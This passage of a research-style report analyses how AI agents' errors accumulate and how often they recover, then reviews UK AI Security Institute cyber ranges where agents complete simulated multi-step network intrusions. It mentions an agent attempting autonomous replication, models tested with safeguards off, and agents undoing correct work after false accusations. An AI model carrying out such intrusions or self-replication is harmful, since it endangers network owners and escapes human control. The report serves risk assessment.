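| Private tasks only | 2 h 19 min | about 50 min | 2.8 |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 16 min | 1.9 |
| Same b for every model | 2 h 41 min | about 1 h 35 min | 1.7 |
| Private tasks only, with the same noise correction | 1 h 43 min | 1 h 1 min | 1.7 |
| Record altered so that every task under 15 minutes is a success | 2 h 54 min | over 2 h | under 1.5 |

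Ord's prediction is too high in every row, but the error varies a lot. The altered record in the last row is hypothetical, since Opus did fail some short tasks. A constant rate can't account for those failures, because an agent with a 12-hour half-life should complete a six-minute task 99.4% of the time, while METR's curve gives 95%. Some of these failures may have little to do with task length, for example because the agent misread an instruction or the task was faulty.

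METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests increasing 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though anything from zero to 50% is hard to rule out. Even a 50% increase would raise Opus's 80% horizon to only 1 hour 45 minutes. The formula therefore probably accounts for some of the gap but not all of it, and differences between tasks are the best-supported explanation for the rest.

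### Ten attempts at a 50% average

An attacker gains much more by trying again when an agent fails by chance than when it fails because it lacks an ability. In each row below, the agent succeeds on half of all single attempts. The last row assumes the agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the tasks where its results vary.

| Tasks behind the 50% average | At least one success in ten attempts at the same task | Ten successes in ten |
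|---|---|---|
| An even chance on every task | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Half always solved, half never solved | 50% | 50% |
| A third always solved, a third never, a third varying | 67% | 33% |

If all the failures are due to chance, an attacker who can retry is almost certain to succeed, and limiting the number of attempts is a good defence. If the agent instead fails only because half the tasks are beyond it, nine more attempts add nothing. The attacker then needs a stronger model or a person with the missing skill, and assessors should worry more about those than about retries. GPT-5's record is closest to the last row, so ten attempts would have raised its success rate on such tasks from about 50% to 67%, far less than the usual pass@10 formula predicts.

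This protection works only against an attacker with one fixed target. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try ten networks once each. If each has an independent 50% chance of being within the agent's ability, at least one break-in is again 99.9% likely. For a copy that has to pay its server bill every month, the mixture poses more risk than chance failure, because an agent that can always do the job will keep doing it.

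At 95% confidence, six failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 39%. An attacker who kept retrying might have succeeded at some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" failed, and only more runs of those tasks would show how many.

### Long tasks and half-finished ones

The choice of model matters most for tasks longer than anyone has tested. For a job that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours, a constant failure rate gives Opus 4.6 about one chance in 16,000 of success, while METR's formula gives it 17%. Neither figure is trustworthy, because the job is far longer than any task in the suite. But an assessor who relied on the constant failure rate could dismiss a threat that has a substantial chance of success under METR's formula. Ord acknowledged in 2026 that agents do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than the original model implied.

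The models also differ in how much partial progress raises the chance of finishing. If an agent with a 12-hour horizon has correctly completed the first half of a 12-hour task, a constant failure rate implies that its chance of finishing has risen from 50% to 71%. The chance is 79% if the failure rate falls during the task (k = 0.6) and 64% if it rises (k = 1.5, roughly Zhao's median estimate).

All three figures depend on the assumption that the first six hours of a 12-hour task are as hard as a six-hour task on its own. METR's data cannot confirm this, because no task in the suite comes in two lengths. Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, and two AI models made more mistakes on the same opening steps when the chain was longer.

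## Experiments on accumulating errors and recovery

A success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that failed a long task after making one mistake it did not repair from an agent that made ten mistakes and repaired nine. To tell these cases apart, researchers have planted errors in agents' histories, made their tools fail, and restarted them from states damaged by an earlier mistake.

### A long task with nothing to plan

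Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long a model could keep carrying out a plan it was given. They gave it a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), it only had to execute the steps.

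If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete at a success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

This is the constant failure rate model, with task length measured in steps instead of minutes. At a 50% success rate, a model with 99% step accuracy can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete about 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Small gains in step accuracy are therefore compatible with the steady doubling of METR's time horizon.

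The researchers first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so the difficulty came from also having to keep track of the total.

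### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall was not just the result of carrying old mistakes forward.

One possible cause of the decline was the growing amount of text the model had to read. Another was that the model had begun to imitate its own mistakes, since language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, which is an effect of length. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than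 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers called this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports something similar in question answering, where wrong answers earlier in a conversation lowered models' performance by 10–62%. The size of the drop had little to do with how good a model was to begin with.

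Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3. Versions trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length were equally accurate at turn 100 whether all their earlier answers were wrong or all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing the task rather than for continuing the text plausibly. The other is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may lead the model to work out each turn afresh.

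Other remedies helped less. Gemma 3 models still copied past errors when the researchers asked them to think step by step. Telling models to recheck the total on every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks soon filled its context window (the text a model can read at once). The Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic errors in the checks. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but this task is unusually suited to that remedy because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past.

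On other tasks, cutting the history can lower success. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four families of tasks and found that success fell faster with task length when the context window was limited. The results also fitted a constant success rate per step, in which the number of steps caused the decline rather than the length of the text. The effect of task length also depends on the kind of work. In the 23,392 runs of *Beyond pass@1* (2026), agents scored 0.81 on both short and long document-processing tasks, but their scores on software tasks fell sharply as the tasks got longer.

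Self-conditioning begins only after an agent's first mistake, so it cannot change the outcome of a task that one wrong step ruins. It matters most on tasks that the agent could still rescue, because it makes another mistake more likely when the agent needs to repair the last one. Sinha and colleagues looked for it in failed runs that other researchers had annotated, taken from more realistic tests. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. These are loose estimates, since an agent may repeat a bad search only because it has no better idea.

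### Step counts for reasoning models

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach that accuracy on more than six words. The table also shows what each reasoning model's result would imply if its errors were independent.

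| Model | Steps completed at 80% success | Implied steps per uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both had implied error rates below 0.2% per step. The counts are rough because the researchers used only 20 to 50 samples for each leading model.

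All of these models date from 2025. Adding numbers from a list is also very different from running an intrusion or a research project, where an agent chooses among many possible actions and more than one plan may be good. Sinha and colleagues considered improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their measure of a completed run also gave no credit for repairing a mistake, which may be what matters most in real work.

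### How recovery changes the arithmetic

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, its effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)r. Its chance of completing 100 steps is that rate raised to the 100th power.

| Share of mistakes repaired (r) | 95% step accuracy | 99% step accuracy | 99.5% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
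| 0% | 0.6% | 36.6% | 60.6% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 60.6% | 77.9% |
| 80% | 36.6% | 81.9% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 60.6% | 90.5% | 95.1% |

If an agent gets a step right with probability p and repairs a mistake with probability r, the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step is (1 − p)(1 − r). Repairing half of all mistakes therefore lowers this chance as much as making half as many. An agent with 95% step accuracy that repairs 90% of its mistakes is as likely to finish as one with 99.5% accuracy that repairs none.

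To recover, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake that caused it, undo the damage and continue with the task. If it manages each of these 90% of the time, its recovery rate r is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With 99% step accuracy, it would complete 71% of its 100-step runs.

Self-conditioning would lower these figures. Suppose the agent's step accuracy drops from 99% to 95% after its first mistake, even if it repairs that mistake. If r is 90%, its chance of completing 100 steps falls from 90.5% to about 80%.

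### Do agents notice their mistakes?

In METR's 2025 count of failure types, o1 got stuck repeating a failed action far less often than GPT-4, which was the clearest early sign of better recovery. Planning and reasoning errors were about as common in both models, accounting for 10 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 13 of o1's 32. Transcripts Kwa and colleagues published from other models show the same change. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo never fixed a misplaced backslash, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made several bad edits to a file and then rewrote all of it.

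The improvement may not be due entirely to the models. METR ran o1 in a different program, which had it propose six actions at each step, score them and carry out the best, and this alone could break a loop. Many of o1's failures also came from giving up too early, which included submitting work without checking it and so having no chance to notice a mistake.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that agents made during ordinary work. They collected 1,259 runs of computer and web tasks. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%), usually within two or three steps. When an agent visibly recognised an error, it typically did so after about one step. Duan and colleagues measured recognition and final repair, but did not separate locating a mistake from undoing it.

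Recovery improved between model generations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors on the computer tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. The newer model also made fewer errors, about 1.0 per run instead of 1.9. Together, these changes cut unrepaired errors from 1.05 to 0.35 per run. Slightly more of that improvement came from making fewer errors than from repairing a larger share of them.

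Partial recovery did little to help agents complete tasks. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. The higher rate with full recovery is probably partly because agents repair more errors and finish more often when tasks are easier. Still, an assessor should not treat a run with several impressive repairs as nearly successful if one serious error remains.

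The results were much worse for mistakes that had already caused a run to fail. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, collected 619 failed runs by six agents that operate a computer through its screen. They found the decisive mistake in each run, removed unrelated earlier mistakes, and restarted the agent from points 0 to 25 steps after the decisive one, which gave 2,250 starting states.

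| Agent's model | Starting states | Noticed an error | Recovered and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 37.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 33.1% | 23.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 30.9% | 12.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 20.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 19.8% | 0.4% |

The two studies' results differ partly because they selected mistakes differently. Duan and colleagues included small slips that agents fixed at once, such as typing in the wrong field. Hu and colleagues started from runs that had failed, so their test excluded mistakes that the agent had repaired. Hu and colleagues' figures are too low to use as r in the formula. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from the beginning, so its 69 states came from the few tasks it found hardest.

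Most of the mistakes in Hu and colleagues' runs also gave no obvious sign that something had gone wrong. Over four-fifths were errors of perception or planning, or wrong decisions about when to stop, and these left the screen looking plausible. In 60% of cases, the problem became visible only at the last step.

Agents are not much better at judging their finished work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. On τ-bench, the customer-service test, most models' ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better than older ones at identifying which tasks they had failed.

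### Locating and undoing a mistake

Hu and colleagues ran agents from each starting state three times to see which part of recovery failed. The agents received either no hint, a warning that an earlier step contained an error, or a full hint that gave the step, the application and the type of error. The warning produced only about a third of the improvement that the full hint did, so for many agents finding the mistake was harder than undoing it. Undoing it was still difficult, since agents built on the leading models failed in more than half of their runs even with the full hint.

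Recovery became harder as more steps passed after the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29% of states immediately after the mistake, 19% after 15 steps and none after 25, by which time the screenshot of the mistake had dropped out of its context. The result at 25 steps is weak evidence, because the published percentages imply that Opus faced only seven states at that distance, and seven failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%.

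Another AI model may not be able to locate the mistake either. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* estimates the effect of having a judge model read each run and restart the agent where the judge thinks the error occurred. With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, the expected success rate would have fallen by seven percentage points. The newest judges also reported errors in 8 out of 10 successful runs, and restarting those runs discarded good work.

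Agents can be too ready to accept that they have made a mistake. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), experimenters falsely accused agents of errors, and the agents undid correct work. Blocking deletions and reversals until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed a second time reduced this by about 72%.

An agent can do worse when a mistake is removed from its history but the mistake's effects remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue 319 half-finished tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong value. They measured the share of the next two or three outstanding items, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end. This share was 66% when the models received a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, and 51% when they received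 a note of the same length with no useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in place, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

A clean history always helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but this limits how widely that result applies. The past answers in the experiment were only text, while an agent that has changed a database needs a record of its mistakes so that it can fix them.

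Recovery also seems to be a skill that developers can train separately. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B further on successful runs, which raised its success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on examples of recovery raised the recovery rate by about ten percentage points. An assessor who is reassured by a model's poor recovery should therefore consider that modest further training could improve it.

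### Injected faults and repeated runs

In fault-injection tests, experimenters break something on purpose and see whether the agent can continue. Most of these faults produce an error message, so the agent needs little skill to notice or locate them.

Rabanser and colleagues set 20% of tool calls to fail, mostly through timeouts, server errors and limits on the number of requests. Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy, but automatic retries made the test milder. According to the published pseudocode, the testing software retried each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive tries. A fault therefore reached the agent in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and an agent that made ten calls would have encountered no faults in about four runs out of five.

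Larger models do not necessarily perform better when tools fail. In the 1,350 runs of *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), the larger of two gpt-oss models kept no greater a percentage of its normal score under tool failures than the smaller one did. Error handling in the surrounding software seemed to matter more than model size.

Random variation makes such tests difficult to score. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) counts an agent as recovered if it reaches the same final state as in a run without faults. But two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so an agent unaffected by the faults would still be counted as failing to recover in more than a third of its runs.

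Rabanser and colleagues also measured this variation, running every task five times. Their consistency score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Scores remained low across the 15 models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, although accuracy rose considerably. Because one failure in five runs lowers a task's score by almost two-thirds, the average can be low even when most tasks have the same result every time, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data.

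An agent that corrects a mistake may still fail the same task later. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tests whether agents' corrections last when they meet the same task again. The correction held at the second encounter in 52.4% of cases and through the third in 42.9%. When agents kept a lesson from each repair, these figures rose to 76.9% and 67.3%. A long-running agent that keeps notes could therefore become more reliable without any change to its model.

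### Mistakes that end an operation

The recovery formula assumes that every mistake can in principle be repaired. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always restore an agent's context to an earlier point but can only partly restore the outside world. Looking something up changes nothing, and some changes can be reversed exactly. Others have no remedy, or only one that costs too much. *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives payments and deletions as examples and notes that very few systems can reverse such effects.

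Suppose that one mistake in five is irreversible. An agent with 99% step accuracy that repairs 90% of its other mistakes then has an r of 72%, and it completes 100 steps 76% of the time instead of 90.5%. Even if it repaired every reversible mistake, it would finish only 82% of its runs, so it would have to make fewer mistakes to do better.

A test's rules can determine which mistakes an agent can recover from. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), experimenters corrupted models' outputs. Agents recovered from 3.3–25.9% of malformed tool calls, often by rereading the tool's instructions and trying again. They never recovered from outputs that contained no valid action, because the test treated these as a lack of progress and ended the run.

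An agent attempting autonomous replication can end its own operation, as one did in Pan and colleagues' experiment when it killed the process running its model. Errors were easier to recover from in the restart experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Pakhomov and colleagues, because the researchers could restore the simulated computers and databases exactly and nobody was trying to stop the agent. An intruder in a real network, by contrast, cannot undo an alert to the defenders.

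## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks

AISI's first two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which testers run multi-step attacks, are "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in places such as factories and power stations. In both, the agent starts with access to the network and has to carry out the rest of the attack. Nobody is there to respond to alarms, so setting one off has no consequences for the agent.

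Experts built each range as a series of steps, each exploiting a weakness, that must be completed in order. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking over all of it, and Cooling Tower has seven. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes, with no extra credit for harder ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers didn't show the agents this score and told them only whether they had finished the whole attack.

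In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours. Its later estimate is about 20 hours.

### From 2 steps to 16

AISI first compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven, and no run completed more than three.

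Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the average number of steps completed by up to 59%, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs at the higher limit. An attacker can do this by spending more money, without any extra skill. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

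Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of steps. If that had continued, Opus 4.6 would have averaged about 22 steps with a billion tokens. But the pattern does not hold for every model. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because the later steps were beyond it, and a version of the newer Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. A run that fails at the token limit may have needed more tokens or been stuck for a long time, and an assessor needs results at several budgets to tell which.

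An attacker could also split 100 million tokens across ten short runs instead of spending them on one long run. McFadyen and colleagues studied other kinds of tasks and found that splitting the budget helped least when the agent's actions had lasting effects on its environment, as in software engineering. Actions in a network attack also have lasting effects, so one long run is probably the better use of the tokens.

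### Steps and hours of work

The best run in AISI's first comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 hours for all 32 (43%). That averages about 16 minutes per step for the first 22 and about 48 minutes per step for the last ten. If human time is a fair guide to difficulty, the steps the agent did not complete were harder on average, and it had done less than half of the work.

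Hours are also an imperfect score. An intruder who stops ten steps short of full control may already have reached files worth stealing, which a company would count as a serious breach. A step count partly reflects this progress, unlike a completion rate, but neither records what the intruder could have taken at each point.

### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, AISI reported the first complete runs of The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The best earlier run also reached 22 steps, but Mythos Preview's average combines three complete runs, which account for 96 of the 220 total steps, with seven that averaged about 18.

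The table shows the same calculation for other models that AISI tested with 100 million tokens. The figures for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, come from a joint test with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Complete runs | Average steps, all runs | Average steps, unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 16 |
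| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | 3 of 10 | 22 | about 18 |

On average, Mythos Preview got six steps further than Opus 4.6. About four of those steps came from the three runs it finished, and its unfinished runs got only about two steps further than the average Opus 4.6 run. Kimi K3 finished once, although its other runs did slightly worse than those of Opus 4.6. This difference in completions may well be luck, since Opus 4.6's ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence.

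AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two versions that each succeed about 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because the earlier version had never completed that range.

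By the summer, complete runs were no longer unusual. CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had finished The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, about three months after Mythos Preview, added a different kind of risk because its developer planned to let anyone download the weights. Once people have the weights, the developer cannot monitor how they use the model or stop them from removing its safeguards.

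### How much warning the averages gave

At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed had risen by about eight in 18 months. Linear growth at that rate would have brought it to all 32 steps in early 2030, and exponential growth, doubling about every seven months, would have done so in early 2027. Mythos Preview completed the attack about two months after Opus 4.6 came out.

Both projections are for the wrong event, because the average reaches 32 steps only when every run succeeds, and an attacker needs just one success. The runs with 100 million tokens were a better guide because they showed how far an agent could get when its operator was willing to spend $85. Even so, an assessor who in February saw an average of 16 steps and a best run of 22 could easily have expected the first completion to be a year away.

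The earlier arithmetic on long tasks helps explain why a complete attack came so soon. If Opus 4.6 had faced the same risk of getting stuck at every step, an average of 16 steps would imply a 22% chance of finishing, and ten runs would have had a 91% chance of including at least one complete attack. None of the ten runs finished. That could have been bad luck, but a few unusually hard steps probably stopped most of the runs. When that happens, the average can stay in the middle of the chain through several model releases and then jump when one model gets past the hard steps.

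GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that it isn't possible to tell from such curves whether an agent stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The difference matters for forecasting because an accomplice or a better tool could supply one missing skill, but an agent that loses track of its plan would probably fail at another step soon after.

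The step counts showed that agents were getting further along the chain, but they were a poor guide to when an agent would first complete it. The distribution of stopping points would have been more useful than the average. If eight runs out of ten stop at the same step, an assessor can examine how hard that step is and start an agent just beyond it to see whether it finishes.

### Separate skills and the cyber time horizon

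AISI also tests individual hacking skills in what it calls its narrow cyber suite. The self-contained tasks include reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code) and breaking into websites. AISI uses the results to estimate a cyber time horizon, much as METR does for software.

Two of AISI's choices lower its time-horizon figure. It reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit in the cyber ranges. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

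In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for about the same period.

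Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. The suite also has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, recent models' success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

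The low limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, since it leaves enough failures to fit a curve, but it is a bad basis for reassurance. If a developer said that a model could handle only 16-minute cyberattacks, the claim would apply to an agent with a low limit and simple scaffolding. A real attacker could easily raise the limit and improve the scaffolding.

Mythos Preview's results also show that an agent can be much better at separate tasks than at completing a whole attack. It passed every long task in the narrow suite, but its newer version failed 4 of 10 runs on The Last Ones with 40 times the budget. The range is longer than any of the separate tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty and completed five fewer steps on the range on average, so agents with similar skills can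 evidently differ in how well they combine them.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 also covered ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, which is to run any code the attacker likes, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones once. That network had easier ways in, so an assessor who had treated browser exploits as necessary for a network attack would have wrongly concluded that the model could not complete it.

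The Last Ones is a single task, so ten runs of it are weak evidence about other attacks of the same length. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 predicts a 42% success rate on software tasks that take a person 20 hours. At that rate, the chance of ten failures in a row on the range would have been about 0.4%. Either hacking is harder for the model than software work of the same length, or this network happens to contain something the model could not do.

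### Subtasks and checkpoints

Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges from 2024, was an earlier attempt to measure partial success. Its designers divided challenges into subtasks, and agents at the time scored higher on the subtasks than on whole challenges.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. When both scores come from the same runs, a finished challenge counts fully towards both, while an unfinished one can only add to the subtask score, so average progress can't be lower than the completion rate. Testers also help the agent when they present subtasks one by one, because each question indicates what to look for next. A high subtask score then means the agent could follow a route someone else had found, an ability useful to an attacker who already knows the route.

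Whole-challenge scores soon caught up with the earlier subtask scores. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best success rate without subtask guidance rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. It cautions that some models may have seen public challenges in training. On Irregular's private tasks, success at the hardest level rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year. The old subtask scores were therefore an accurate sign of what agents would soon do unaided, although they did not show exactly when.

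Irregular concluded in late 2025 that agents could not carry out whole intrusions alone. The agents wrote correct commands and proposed sensible next moves, but they lost track of the network and did not know what else to try when a route was blocked. Irregular warned against assuming this weakness would last, and Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones within about five months.

A step count can also mislead about which skill an agent lacks. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. It had not reached the part that would test its ability to attack industrial equipment, so the result was not evidence about that ability.

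Shao and colleagues built their tests around that problem. For each task, they choose a gating checkpoint, the earliest point at which an agent has what it needs to use the skill being tested. They report how many runs reach the checkpoint and how many of those succeed. In their main task, an agent must find a value and reuse it later, and it reaches the gating checkpoint when it sees the value.

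Gemini 2.5 Flash had trouble reaching the checkpoint, but across the larger experiment it completed 97.6% of the runs in which it saw the value. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newer model, usually found the value but completed only 36.1% of the runs in which it did. The hint that had helped Gemini 2.5 Flash find the value lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of finding it from 98.9% to 79.1%.

In the most relevant runs, the models received a message with no useful content. The newer model saw the value in 98.9% of these runs and completed 44.0%, while the older one saw it in 65.5% and completed 64.4%. An assessor who ranked the models by this checkpoint would have wrongly judged the newer one more likely to finish. The study does not identify what stopped the newer model. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may have suited it badly, but that is only a guess.

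An agent can also complete a task without using the intended skill. In another of these tests, the researchers wanted to see whether agents would retry a method after an unclear result. The agents succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, but no agent retried the method and got a second unclear result. They switched to another method instead, so the success rate was not evidence of how they handle repeated uncertainty.

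Checkpoints like these are most useful for identifying what an agent still lacks. They are much less useful for measuring how close it is to finishing, unless runs that reach the checkpoint usually succeed. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators have to recheck whether this holds for every new model, even on the same task.

### Zero Energy and defended networks

After April, AISI built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December 2026, it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route,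 so an agent has to find unintended weaknesses.

GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this range is above about 74%. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated fault in the testing equipment stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt.

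GPT-5.6 Sol almost completed The Last Ones on average, as The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes. Its failures on Zero Energy could have reassured an assessor that harder networks were still safe from agents working alone. OpenAI's next generation of models then succeeded on Zero Energy every time. On The Last Ones, models had gone through a period of succeeding in three or six of ten attempts, but no tested model had this kind of partial success on Zero Energy.

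AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so members of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The missing security team is probably the more important of these two caveats. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At that price, an attacker could afford to try many networks.

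Even a small chance of detection at each step would lower the success rate of a long attack. If every step of The Last Ones carried a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then shut the intruder out, only 52% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded would still finish. The newer Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from about six in ten to three in ten. An agent takes many actions in each step, so the real risk of detection could be much higher, though an agent that knew it was being watched might act more carefully. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would be more informative than another test on an undefended network.

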